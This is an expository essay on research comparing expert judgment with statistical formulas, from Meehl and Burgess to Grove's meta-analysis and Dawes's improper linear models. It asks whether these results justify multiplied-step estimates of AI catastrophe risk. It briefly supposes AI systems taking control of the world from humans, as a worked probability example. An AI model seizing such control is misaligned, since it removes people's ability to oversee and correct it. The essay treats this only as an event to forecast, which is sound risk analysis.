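# Clinical versus statistical prediction, and whether it supports numerical estimates of AI risk

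## Experts, formulas and estimates built from parts

Psychologists have long debated whether a trained person who weighs the evidence in their head predicts better or worse than an explicit rule applied to the same evidence. Paul Meehl (1920–2003), a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the debate its name with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In the studies he collected in the book, and in most later ones, the rule did at least as well as the expert.

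Meehl's finding has drawn attention from people who estimate the chance of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. There is no record of past AI catastrophes, so any estimate has to come from judgment. A forecaster can estimate the overall probability directly, or split the question into steps, judge the probability of each and multiply. If rules combine evidence better than people do, the multiplied figure would seem to deserve more trust, but that depends on exactly what the finding covers.

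### Meehl's question

The book grew out of lectures Meehl gave in 1947, when psychologists still disagreed over whether statistics had any bearing on an individual person. The personality psychologist Gordon Allport had argued in 1942 that a delinquent from a broken home does not have an 80% chance of reoffending merely because 80% of such delinquents reoffend. Allport thought his chances depend on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill later answered this kind of objection by arguing that if every patient were truly unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients would be worthless too. Benjamin Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) places Meehl between the two men and nearer to Hill.

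Meehl narrowed the dispute to something researchers could test. The test applies to decisions with a small set of possible outcomes, such as whether an applicant will do well in law school, whether a prisoner will violate parole, or whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide if the hospital sends her home. The expert and the rule get the same information about each case, and researchers compare how often their predictions come true over many cases. Recht stresses that Meehl thought the clinician's expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

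Meehl called the expert's method "clinical". Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe it as informal contemplation of the evidence, sometimes with discussion among colleagues. A plainer name is holistic judgment, in which a person reaches an overall estimate in their head without a stated rule. Mechanical combination uses an explicit rule that always gives the same answer for the same information. Someone may simply choose the rule, as a legislature does when it sets the income limit for a tax credit. Statistical (or actuarial) prediction is mechanical combination whose rule comes from recorded past outcomes, as a life insurer's tables do. All statistical prediction is therefore mechanical, but many mechanical rules are not statistical, and much of the argument about AI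 depends on that difference.

Researchers compare the two methods by checking their predictions against an outcome, called the criterion, such as a law school applicant's first-year grades. Validity is the correlation between the predictions and the criterion. A validity of 0 means the predictions are no guide to the grades, and a validity of 1 means they track the grades perfectly. A rule fitted to past applicants will have picked up some chance patterns in that group, so researchers cross-validate it by testing it on applicants whose records weren't used to fit it.

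A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities she states match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the students to whom she gave a 70% chance of graduating should graduate. A forecaster can have high validity and still be poorly calibrated, because she could overstate every student's chances by ten points and still put the students in the right order.

### Collecting information and combining it

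Meehl compared only ways of combining the facts about a case, which is the last stage of a prediction. Someone first has to gather those facts, and often has to rate things that no instrument measures, such as how withdrawn a patient seems. Grove and Meehl point out that the two stages vary independently. A psychologist can interpret a page of test scores by impression or put the scores into an equation. A team can talk over the notes of an interview, or a clerk can code them as numbers and look up the result in a table.

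An early study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia shows how much expert judgment a mechanical rule can contain. In 1941, Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting which patients would improve. Some items were nearly objective, such as how long the psychosis had lasted. Others were heavily interpretive, such as whether the patient had a Freudian "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. Wittman weighted the items by judgment, based on the importance earlier studies had given them. Grove and Meehl report that the scale made the right forecast for 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff meeting in conference. Hospital staff also judged the outcomes of treatment, which probably raised the psychiatrists' score. The ratings required the kind of inference psychiatrists made every day, and the scale replaced only the final weighing.

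An expert's overall judgment can be one input to a statistical prediction. Hakeem (1945), in *Glueck Method of Parole Prediction Applied to 1,861 Cases of Burglars*, related 23 facts about burglars paroled in Illinois to how they fared. The fact most closely associated with the result was the overall prognosis that prison sociologists and psychiatrists made after studying the whole case history. Of the men with a favourable prognosis, 73% completed parole without a violation, against 27% of those with an unfavourable one. Hakeem made this prognosis one of six factors in a prediction table.

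Meehl's finding therefore leaves experts a large role as observers and raters. This matters for AI risk estimates, where every input is somebody's judgment and the rule only combines the inputs.

### Burgess and the Illinois parolees

The oldest comparison Meehl found, and one of the simplest, dates from the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to find out how men who kept the terms of their parole differed from men who broke them. He settled on 21 factors, including age, type of offence, previous offences and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each factor 1 if it was favourable and 0 if not, then added up the scores. Every factor counted equally, so a man's total could run from 0 to 21.

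According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with the highest totals (16 or more favourable factors) failed on parole, while 19 of the 25 with the lowest (fewer than five) did. Burgess counted more than the new crimes Recht describes as failures. Hakeem, who adopted Burgess's definition, counted any breach of the parole conditions, including leaving the state or riding in a car without permission.

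Burgess then set his tally beside the opinions of prison psychiatrists, who had sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. For the comparison, he predicted success for any man with at least ten favourable factors. Recht gives these figures for two psychiatrists:

| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation | Men left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
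| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | some |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | some |
| Burgess's tally | 86% | 51% | none |

On these numbers, the tally was one point better than the first psychiatrist at predicting success and 21 points better at predicting violation. It matched the second psychiatrist at predicting violation and was six points better at predicting success. It also covered every man, which is an advantage because a judge who can skip the hard cases will look more accurate on the rest. But about half of the men it marked as violators did not violate.

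Accounts of the study differ. Grove and Meehl describe 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, correcting Meehl's own book, which gave the total as 1,000. The smaller figure may come from a single prison, since Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, lists a table from Burgess's study that covers 1,000 cases at Joliet. Grove and Meehl report that the three psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. On either account, the simple tally did about as well as the psychiatrists overall, or better.

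Grove and Meehl note that Burgess fixed his list of factors in advance, relied on expert opinion about whether each one predicted success or failure on parole, and weighted them all equally. Because he fitted no weights and had such a large sample, cross-validation was unlikely to lower his accuracy much. This makes the study attractive to people who hope to use a rule where there are no past outcomes to fit it to. But Burgess had parole records, and he needed them to learn that his tally worked.

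### The broken leg

The most natural objection to such rules is that they miss unusual facts. Meehl raised it himself, with an example that is now standard in the literature. In Grove and Meehl's version, a sociologist's equation gives a certain professor a .84 probability of going to the cinema on a Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including, so the sociologist should overrule it.

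Meehl accepted this and then asked how often experts who overrule a table are right to do so. An override is itself a prediction, so someone can tally overrides and compare them with what happened. Meehl ended his book on this thought, with the line "always the actuary will have the final word". Suppose that an expert and a table each make yes-or-no predictions about 100 parolees and agree on 80 of them. Their scores can differ only on the other 20, where exactly one of them is right each time. If the expert is right in 8 of the 20, he finishes four hits behind the table. Grove and Meehl argue in reverse that, because experts in the studies did not outscore the rules overall, their overrides must have been wrong at least as often as right.

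In Grove and Meehl's analysis, a real broken leg is special because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows how the injury affects a person's plans for the evening. A parole board's hunch that a prisoner has had a change of heart is much shakier on both counts. The board may be wrong about the change, and even a genuine one may not keep him out of trouble.

Grove and Meehl point out a gap in the argument from totals. Experts also depart from a rule because they weigh ordinary facts inconsistently, with no special circumstance in mind. These errors could outweigh a smaller number of justified overrides. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of departure, and they advised experts to set a high threshold for overruling an equation. Nobody can apply even this advice with confidence to an event that has never happened. Meehl's reply to the broken-leg objection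 depends on a series of cases in which someone can count the hits and misses.

### From parole to AI catastrophe

A decomposed estimate is a probability or quantity computed from separately judged parts. Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that AI systems take control of the world from human beings within fifty years. She splits the event into two steps. She gives a 40% chance that developers build systems capable of doing it in that time, and a 10% chance that, if developers build them, the systems go on to take control. The rule for joining the two numbers comes from probability theory:

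P(built and take control) = P(built) × P(take control, given built) = 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

Her decomposed estimate is 4%. Before multiplying, she might have considered the question as a whole and said "about 15%". Both figures rest on the same knowledge, and she has to decide which to believe. These numbers are invented, but the researcher Joe Carlsmith has published a much-discussed estimate of this type with six steps. Anyone who accepts 0.4 and 0.1 must accept their product, 0.04, so if the figure is wrong, the fault lies in the judged inputs or in a list of steps that omits another route to the same outcome.

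The argument that she should trust the 4% because of Meehl's finding joins three claims:

1. Mechanical combination predicts better than holistic judgment.
2. It does so even without outcome data, that is, without records of what happened in past cases of the kind in question.
3. Multiplying judged probabilities is the same kind of combination as the rules in the studies.

The evidence for these three claims is uneven. There is good evidence that mechanical combination does as well as experts or better, since experts were clearly more accurate in only eight of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl report. The usual authority for rules made without outcome data is Robyn Dawes's 1979 article *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, which presents evidence that weighted sums predict better than clinical intuition even when nobody has chosen the weights to fit the outcomes.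 But Dawes was writing about using numerical predictors to predict a numerical criterion, and a researcher needs to observe that criterion to know which method predicted better. The least tested claim is that multiplying judged probabilities is like using the rules in the studies. Burgess added up recorded facts about many men and could compare one man's total with another's, whereas the forecaster multiplies her own opinions about a single event.

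There are three common views on whether the success of simple formulas supports estimates of AI risk built from parts. The first is that it does, because crude rules that nobody fitted to outcomes have beaten expert intuition in many fields, so a forecaster should expect the figure she gets by multiplying the probabilities of the parts to be more accurate than her overall impression. The second is that formulas beat experts only where people can count outcomes, because otherwise nobody can set the rule properly or discover that it has failed. The third is that splitting an estimate into parts makes forecasters more consistent and lets critics see which number they reject, but nobody has shown that the resulting probabilities are accurate.

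## What the comparisons of experts and formulas found

The three views agree on what the studies found but disagree about what follows from it. The results are unusually consistent on the narrow question Meehl asked. But the size of the formula's lead varies a good deal, and it disappears in some medical studies, so it helps to know what information the experts had and how researchers scored the predictions.

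### From twenty studies to 136

Meehl's 1954 book covered about twenty comparisons. In one of them, from 1943, Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of freshmen's grades with those of an equation. The equation used an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both, plus more test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form the student filled in about things like hobbies and the magazines at home, and an interview. Grove and Meehl report that the counsellors did about as well as the equation for women, but that for men the equation accounted for eight percentage points more of the variation in grades.

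Clinicians did not clearly outperform formulas in any of the twenty comparisons. Meehl at first credited them with one win, but the researchers in that study had inflated their statistics, and he should have scored it as a tie. *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (Pederson, 1974) reports that Meehl had 27 studies by 1957, and clinicians had still not won any.

William Grove later led a much larger review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000). It pooled the 136 studies his team could find in which people and a mechanical rule had predicted the same outcome in health or human behaviour, which contained 617 comparisons. The outcomes included psychiatric diagnoses, recovery after treatment, job success, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms. Some of the judges had no experience of the task, and others were medical subspecialists.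 The rules ranged from a cut-off on a single test score to elaborate computer programs.

The team tried to make the comparisons fair. Both methods had to make predictions about the same people. The team excluded comparisons in which experts could decline to judge hard cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists could, while the formula had to cover everyone. It also excluded studies in which the expert and the formula each had information the other lacked. In most of the remaining studies the expert had more information than the formula, and in none did the formula have more.

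Because the studies reported accuracy in different units, the team converted everything to a common scale and took the median difference within each study. For hit rates the usual conversion is the arcsine of the square root. A study counted as a clear win if the difference on this scale was at least 0.1. Grove and Meehl illustrate the threshold with an expert who is right 50% of the time and a formula that is right 60% of the time:

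arcsin √0.60 − arcsin √0.50 = 0.886 − 0.785 = 0.101

When hit rates are high, a smaller gap is enough, so a formula with a 90% hit rate clearly beats an expert with 83%. For validities, the threshold is roughly the gap between .57 and .50.

By this standard, the formula clearly won 63 of the 136 studies, the expert clearly won eight, and the two were about equal in the other 65. (Grove and Meehl's 1996 count was 64, eight and 64.) On average, the formulas' predictions were about 10% more accurate than the experts'. The formula won by a substantial margin in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

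Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favor because it is cheaper. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under supervision. The saving matters to a parole board with thousands of cases, but someone who wants the best possible estimate of one important event has little reason to prefer the formula when the two methods tie.

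The eight wins for the experts have no obvious pattern, coming from different fields and different kinds of expert. This disappointed Grove's team, since one aim of the project was to find areas where clinicians do better. In seven of the eight, the expert had more data than the formula. Grove and Meehl attributed the wins to that advantage and chance, which is reasonable for eight results in 136. Experts' professional training and years of experience made little difference to how they did against the formula. The type of formula mattered somewhat. Weighted sums, such as those from regression, did best, and unweighted sums of raw scores did less well.

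### What the experts knew

In Grove's data, the formula's lead over the experts was larger when the experts had access to an interview, although the extra information would seem likely to help them.

In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania. Interviewers met prisoners, read their files and rated their prospects, including the risk of future crime. The parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 decisions. Within a year, about a quarter of the men it released had failed on parole. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted the failures, and the highest correlation was .06. A formula using three facts (the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules) had a correlation of .22 with failure. Among men convicted of new crimes, the interviewers'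 ratings of potential for violence had a correlation of .27 with the seriousness of the crime, compared with .45 for past heroin use.

The formula predicted better than the experts, but its validity of .22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. The studies don't show that formulas predict well, and Harrison Gough, who reviewed the early comparisons in 1963, thought both methods inadequate.

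Dawes and colleagues explain that what a comparison shows depends on the information each side has. If the expert and the formula have the same facts, any difference in accuracy comes from how they combine them, and in these comparisons the formula has consistently done better. If the expert has additional facts and still does worse, the case for the formula is stronger. But if the expert has additional facts and does better, it is unclear whether the facts or the expert's judgment made the difference, since the formula might have done better with the same facts.

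In some medical studies, doctors predicted better than formulas. In 1989 a critical care specialist predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for the severity of illness. The specialist had examined the patients, taken their histories and read their laboratory results. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival to hospital discharge better than such clinical judgment. In another 1989 study, doctors who saw their patients also predicted better than a formula based on Bayes' theorem. Dawes and colleagues suspect that these doctors noticed something useful in the examination, which a formula could include once someone recorded it.

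### Gathering the facts and weighing them

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Sawyer sorted the existing comparisons by two questions: how did someone gather the facts, and how did someone combine them? Pederson counts 45 studies in Sawyer's survey. He then used Sawyer's scheme to compare ways of assessing managers in the Canadian public service. These are four of Sawyer's methods:

| Method | How the facts are gathered | How they are combined |
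|---|---|---|
| Pure clinical | By a person's judgment | In the head |
| Trait ratings | By a person's judgment | By a rule |
| Pure statistical | By tests or records | By a rule |
| Mechanical composite | Both ways | By a rule |

Meehl had asked only about the last column. Sawyer's scheme lets a researcher see whether an expert is weak at observing or at weighing the information. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) conclude from both Sawyer's review and Grove's that people are good at collecting information and less good at combining it into a prediction.

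Hillel Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, separates the two stages of judging features and combining those judgments. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features they considered relevant to the severity of the disease, and also gave an overall rating of severity. Their overall ratings bore almost no relation to how long the patients lived. When Einhorn combined the nine separate ratings with a formula and tested it against actual survival, he got a modest but significant prediction. So the pathologists had seen something useful on the slides but lost it when they made their overall ratings. The formula depended on their ratings of the features and also on the survival times, which Einhorn used to fit it.

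### Clinics, offices and universities

A later review, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006), covered 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners. It used 67 studies to calculate 92 differences in accuracy between clinical and statistical methods. Overall, the statistical methods were somewhat more accurate. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of the differences, the gain in accuracy was 13%. The gap varied with the type of prediction, the setting, the formula and how much information each side had. The review advises counselling psychologists on when to use a formula and when clinical judgment is enough.

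Kuncel and colleagues looked at hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. In each study somebody had combined information about applicants in the head, and a formula had combined much the same information. Average validities were as follows:

| What they predicted | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement at work | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
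| University grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic outcomes | .47 | .46 |

The formula's lead is most striking for job performance, where its validity is more than 50% higher than the experts', even though the experts knew the jobs and the organisations and often had more information about the applicants. The collection also includes Sarbin's study, in which the counsellors' predictions had a validity of .35 for one group of students, compared with .45 for the equation. Squaring those figures shows that the counsellors' predictions accounted for 12% of the variation in grades and the equation's for 20%, which is the eight-point gap that Grove and Meehl report for men.

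The formula's figures are somewhat uncertain because Kuncel and colleagues had to estimate how much validity each regression equation would lose with new applicants. The averages above use the more generous correction. Under the strictest correction, the formula no longer did better than the experts on two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not do better than the formula on either. Results also vary between individual studies. In a 1964 study of 38 students, faculty ratings had a validity of .74 and the formula .54.

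### Doctors and diagnostic rules

Rules for medical diagnosis have a less impressive record. They are often short checklists with a score, and they help doctors decide who needs further tests. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies of 13 medical conditions in which a rule and doctors judged the same patients, and an objective test then established who had the disease.

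They kept two kinds of error apart. A doctor or rule can miss a sick patient, or can send a healthy one for unnecessary tests. The 46 comparisons came out like this:

| Sick patients missed by the rule, compared with doctors | Comparisons | The other kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | 2 | The rule raised more false alarms in both |
| About the same | 36 | The rule raised fewer false alarms in 9 |
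| More | 8 | The rule raised fewer false alarms in 2 |

No comparison had a rule that both missed fewer sick patients and ruled out the disease in more people than doctors did. Sanders and colleagues conclude that such rules are rarely better than clinical judgment. They think most of the differences come from the risk thresholds that doctors and rules use. Suppose a doctor and a rule are equally good at ranking patients by risk, but the doctor orders tests for anyone whose risk seems to be above 2% and the rule does so only above 5%. The rule will miss more disease and raise fewer false alarms. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

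This contradicts Grove's finding less directly than it may seem to. Nearly half of Grove's studies were ties, and 36 of these 46 comparisons were ties on missed diagnoses. But formulas clearly won in many of Grove's studies, and these comparisons show no similar pattern. Anyone who cites the general finding as a reason to trust a formula in a new field has to account for a large branch of medicine where carefully built rules, derived from patients with known outcomes, mostly matched the doctors.

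### Holt's objections

Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist, was Meehl's most persistent critic. In 1958 he argued that the comparisons were unfair to clinicians. A good clinician studies the outcome, works out which facts help predict it and tests those ideas on earlier cases before making predictions about new people. Holt called this sophisticated clinical prediction. In the comparisons, he said, naive clinicians often had to answer unfamiliar questions with whatever data were available, while the formula was based on earlier cases with known outcomes.

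He also objected to treating the final weighing of evidence as all of prediction, because judgment enters at every earlier stage. Meehl could accept this, and Sawyer's classification covers the earlier stages.

The complaint about unprepared experts is harder to dismiss, because years of practice are different from systematic practice with feedback. A psychiatrist may work for decades without learning what became of most of the patients she assessed. Defenders of the formulas can still point out that experience hardly affected the results in Grove's data, that the hiring experts knew the jobs well, and that Einhorn's pathologists had chosen the nine features themselves.

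Holt also distrusted the running count of studies favoring formulas or clinicians because many of the studies were poor, as Meehl had admitted. Pederson notes Meehl's reservations that little was known about the clinicians' skills and that many researchers had not cross-validated their formulas. Later reviewers screened their studies more strictly and still found that formulas did better in most fields, though by smaller margins in some. But the count mixes careful experiments with careless ones, and a result of 63 to eight makes the typical gap between formulas and clinicians look bigger than it is.

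Other clinicians objected that their job is to change people's behaviour, not to predict it. Grove and Meehl replied that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help.

### Jury consultants against machine learning

A recent experiment has the same imbalance that bothered Holt. American lawyers sometimes hire consultants to predict which potential jurors will favour their side. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues, 2026), 410 people recruited online filled in a questionnaire about their background and attitudes, read a summary of a wrongful dismissal case and gave a verdict. Three professional consultants read the questionnaires and the case, and predicted which side each juror would favour. Murthy and colleagues trained two machine-learning programs on the answers and verdicts of 273 jurors and tested them on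 the other 137.

The consultants' majority vote was right for 95 of the 137 test jurors (69.3%). The better program, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was right for 112 (81.8%). The paper's precision and recall figures imply that 78 of the jurors gave the more common verdict, so always guessing that verdict would have been right for 57%. Both the consultants and the program did better than that, and the program's margin over 57% was about twice the consultants'.

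Murthy and colleagues describe the two sides as working with identical information. Both had the same questionnaires, but the programs had also learned from 273 verdicts in the same case, which consultants don't see before a real trial and didn't see in the experiment. The result shows how well a rule can predict when it has plenty of outcomes from an almost identical situation, but not how a formula would do against the consultants if neither side had any verdicts to learn from. The paper's numbers also need an explanation, because Murthy and colleagues say they removed jurors who chose neither side, yet the two groups still add up to the original 410.

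### Experts who may overrule the formula

Grove and Meehl argue that when a formula and an admissions committee give different answers, a dean has to choose between them, because the same applicant can't be both admitted and rejected. This is their reply to clinicians, who often say that they use both methods and don't need to choose.

A common compromise is to show experts the formula's prediction and let them change it. Dawes and colleagues report that in the few settings where researchers had tested this, the experts did worse than the formula alone. In a 1968 study by Lewis Goldberg, experts given a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis using personality test results made less valid judgments than the rule alone.

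In 1986 Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen tested the same idea with baseball. They showed people pairs of candidates for the National League's Most Valuable Player award between 1940 and 1961, leaving out pitchers, and asked which one had won. They told everyone, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher in the league had won 70% of the time. Always following that rule would have produced 14 correct answers. People who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14. The more knowledgeable group did worse, apparently because they used the rule less often, even though some of them might have simply remembered who won.

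These experiments are small and artificial, and Dawes and colleagues regret that there are so few. Evidence from working institutions is more mixed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications at a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, based on the applicant's predicted chance of admission. The score came from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of the applicants, but getting the higher of the two scores didn't noticeably raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers largely relied on their own judgment. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether they were right to, and argue that admissions decisions have no single objective answer to test against.

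They also review studies in which overrides had visible effects. Staff on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is the closest case here to Meehl's broken leg, since the staff seem to have noticed something the score did not reflect. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges overruled recommendations based on risk scores to impose harsher bail terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Virginia judges who received risk scores at sentencing were lenient with young offenders despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The state did not get the public safety gains that the designers had expected.

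Another way to use both is to average the expert's forecast with the formula's. In a 1990 study of business forecasts, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch recommended a mixture of "50% model and 50% manager", because the managers had information that the models lacked. Averaging is a mechanical rule that takes the expert's overall opinion as an input, as Hakeem's parole table did. The expert can no longer decide case by case when to override the formula.

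### The fields and outcomes in the studies

Nearly all of this evidence concerns individual people. Dawes and colleagues list ten areas in which statistical prediction had done better: academic success, bankruptcy, length of life, military training, heart attacks, brain damage, parole, dismissal from the police, psychiatric diagnosis and violence. Only bankruptcy concerns firms rather than people, and there too the researchers had a group of similar cases. Loan officers tried to identify which 30 of 60 firms would fail and were right 74% of the time, while a formula was right 82% of the time.

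Grove's team left out forecasts of the weather, stock prices and horse races because they were studying predictions of human health and behaviour. The 136 studies therefore can't settle how formulas compare with experts on physical systems or markets, let alone on a new technology. Grove's team also excluded studies that didn't report how accurate each method was.

The outcome was sometimes another person's opinion. Many of the hiring studies used supervisors' ratings to measure job performance, and hospital staff judged the results in the electroshock study. These judgments may be imperfect, but researchers could still compare each prediction with them and count the errors.

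These comparisons were possible only because outcomes varied from case to case. Some parolees failed and others didn't, and some firms survived while others didn't. If every case in a study had the same outcome, the correlation between predictions and outcomes would be undefined, since a correlation requires both to vary. The hit rate wouldn't help either, because if the event never happened, anyone who always predicted that it wouldn't would get the highest score.

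## The case that the finding carries over without outcome data

Researchers needed recorded outcomes to show that formulas predict at least as well as experts, but not always to build the formulas. Burgess gave each of his 21 factors one point and fitted no weights. If rules that crude can match or beat experts, someone with no past cases to learn from might also gain by writing down a rule. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Anyone who thinks Meehl's finding supports numerical estimates of AI risk needs something like Dawes's argument.

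### What experts do well

Dawes thought that people, and experts especially, are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". By coding he meant turning what they observe into a rating or a number. For example, a chess grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert does, but knows which ones to look at. On this view, the expert should choose the factors and say whether each one raises or lowers the estimate, and a formula should add them up.

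Dawes uses two applicants to graduate school to show how hard it is to add up different measures in one's head. One has a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard entrance test, and an undergraduate grade average of 3.3. The other has 680 and 3.7. Most judges would let strength on one measure make up for weakness on the other. To do that well, they would need to know how widely each measure varies among applicants and how well it predicts success, and few of them know either.

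Dawes's main evidence that experts lose information when they combine it is Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease. But Einhorn used the patients' survival times to set the weights in his formula, so his result doesn't show that, without those times, anyone could have extracted the information in the pathologists' observations.

To predict without outcome data, Dawes needed a different kind of formula. He called a weighted sum "proper" if its weights best fit the recorded outcomes, as in regression. In an improper linear model, the weights come from elsewhere, such as intuition or an expert's past judgments, or they are all equal or even random.

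### Replacing the expert with a copy

Henry Wallace, later US Vice-President, suggested as early as 1923 using a linear model to work out how a corn judge reached his ratings. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, proposed modelling experts' judgments specifically where there is no reliable record of outcomes. One of his examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from a telephone call how likely the caller is to kill himself. The psychologist has learned something from experience but only occasionally finds out what happened to a caller, so nobody can fit a formula to the outcomes.

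Goldberg argued that the psychologist's predictions could improve even without outcome data. The psychologist is sometimes tired or distracted, so he doesn't always give the same answer to the same facts. This unwanted variation, called noise, can only make him less accurate. To remove it, a researcher records facts about many callers (sex, earlier attempts, whether a weapon is at hand) along with the psychologist's rating of each caller, then uses regression to find the weights on those facts that best reproduce his ratings. The resulting formula is a model of the judge, and the older literature calls this method bootstrapping. The formula keeps his usual way of weighing the facts and drops the variation. It also drops anything he does well that a weighted sum can't reproduce, such as noticing a telling combination of facts.

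Whether the copy predicts better than the original depends on which of these losses is larger. Goldberg used an equation that separates them:

validity of the judge = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

validity of the model = G × Re

Re is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the facts. Rs measures how closely a weighted sum can reproduce the judge's ratings, so it falls as he becomes less consistent. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and C reflects whatever the judge gets right that no weighted sum captures.

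Goldberg tested the method on cases with known outcomes. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used the personality test results of 861 psychiatric patients to rate how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For the typical psychologist, G was .68, Re was .46, Rs was .77 and C was .08. The first part of the judge's equation comes to .24 and the second to about .05, for a total of .29. (Goldberg reports .28, since these are averages over 29 people.) The model's validity is .68 × .46, or .31. Replacing the psychologist with the model of his judgments gave up the .05 that came from insight and recovered the .07 lost through inconsistency.

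The gain from .28 to .31 was small but widespread. According to Dawes, the model did better than the psychologist in 26 of the 29 cases. In a study at the University of Illinois, the model outperformed every one of 80 judges predicting students' grades. The one published exception Dawes knew of was Libby's 1976 study of loan officers and bankrupt firms. The 43 officers classified an average of 44.4 of the 60 firms correctly, and their models classified 43.3 correctly. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some badly skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the models then beat the officers. Dawes added that the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 48 firms correctly.

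Goldberg wrote that if judges don't beat their models in tests like these, where researchers can check, "it is reasonable to assume that this same result would be obtained" where they can't, as in cases like the suicide centre. Every argument for carrying the finding over to AI needs a similar assumption. That assumption is more plausible for the suicide centre than for AI, because the centre handles many callers, each with a similar list of recorded facts, and someone could in principle trace what happened to them.

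### Random weights and equal weights

In 1971, Dawes explained the success of these copies as the result of judges following sound principles badly, with the formula capturing the principles without the lapses. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, withdrew this explanation, writing "I was wrong". He had realized that any weighted sum might beat the judges, even if its weights did not come from an expert, so he asked a research assistant to try random weights. The assistant fixed the direction of each factor in advance, so that a higher score always counted towards the outcome, and drew the size of each weight from a normal distribution. The assistant made 10,000 such formulas for each data set.

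Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974, and Dawes used them again in his 1979 article. The table below shows average validities, with the cross-validated figure for a regression in the last column.

| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
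| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Oregon students' later faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
| Values of drawn ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

The data on grades come from 90 first-year graduate students in psychology. The judges, also graduate students, had ten facts about each student, including test scores, college grades and peer ratings of extraversion. The Illinois judges' predictions had a validity of .33. Formulas modeled on those predictions reached .50, formulas with random weights .51 and formulas with equal weights .60. The regression, which was fitted to actual grades, reached only .57 on new cases.

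The Oregon faculty ratings are closer to an ordinary admissions decision. Faculty members rated students who had been in the psychology department for several years, on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes predicted the ratings from the GRE, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. The admissions committee's opinions correlated .19 with the faculty ratings, while the sum of the three measures, put on a common scale, correlated .48. The .19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year.

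In a laboratory experiment, people learned from feedback to estimate the values of ellipses. Experimenters had computed each value by multiplying the ellipse's size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. People did well, but a plain sum of the three properties did better, correlating .97 with the true values, even though it was not the true rule.

Equal weights beat the judges in all five rows and the regression in three of the four where Dawes gives a figure. The two rows on grades describe the same 90 students, so the table overstates the number of independent successes. Dawes reports that a regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor before its weights reliably beat equal ones. In the table, equal weights predicted better than the regression on the Illinois data, which had nine students per predictor, but the regression was much better on the psychiatric data, which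 had 78 patients per predictor.

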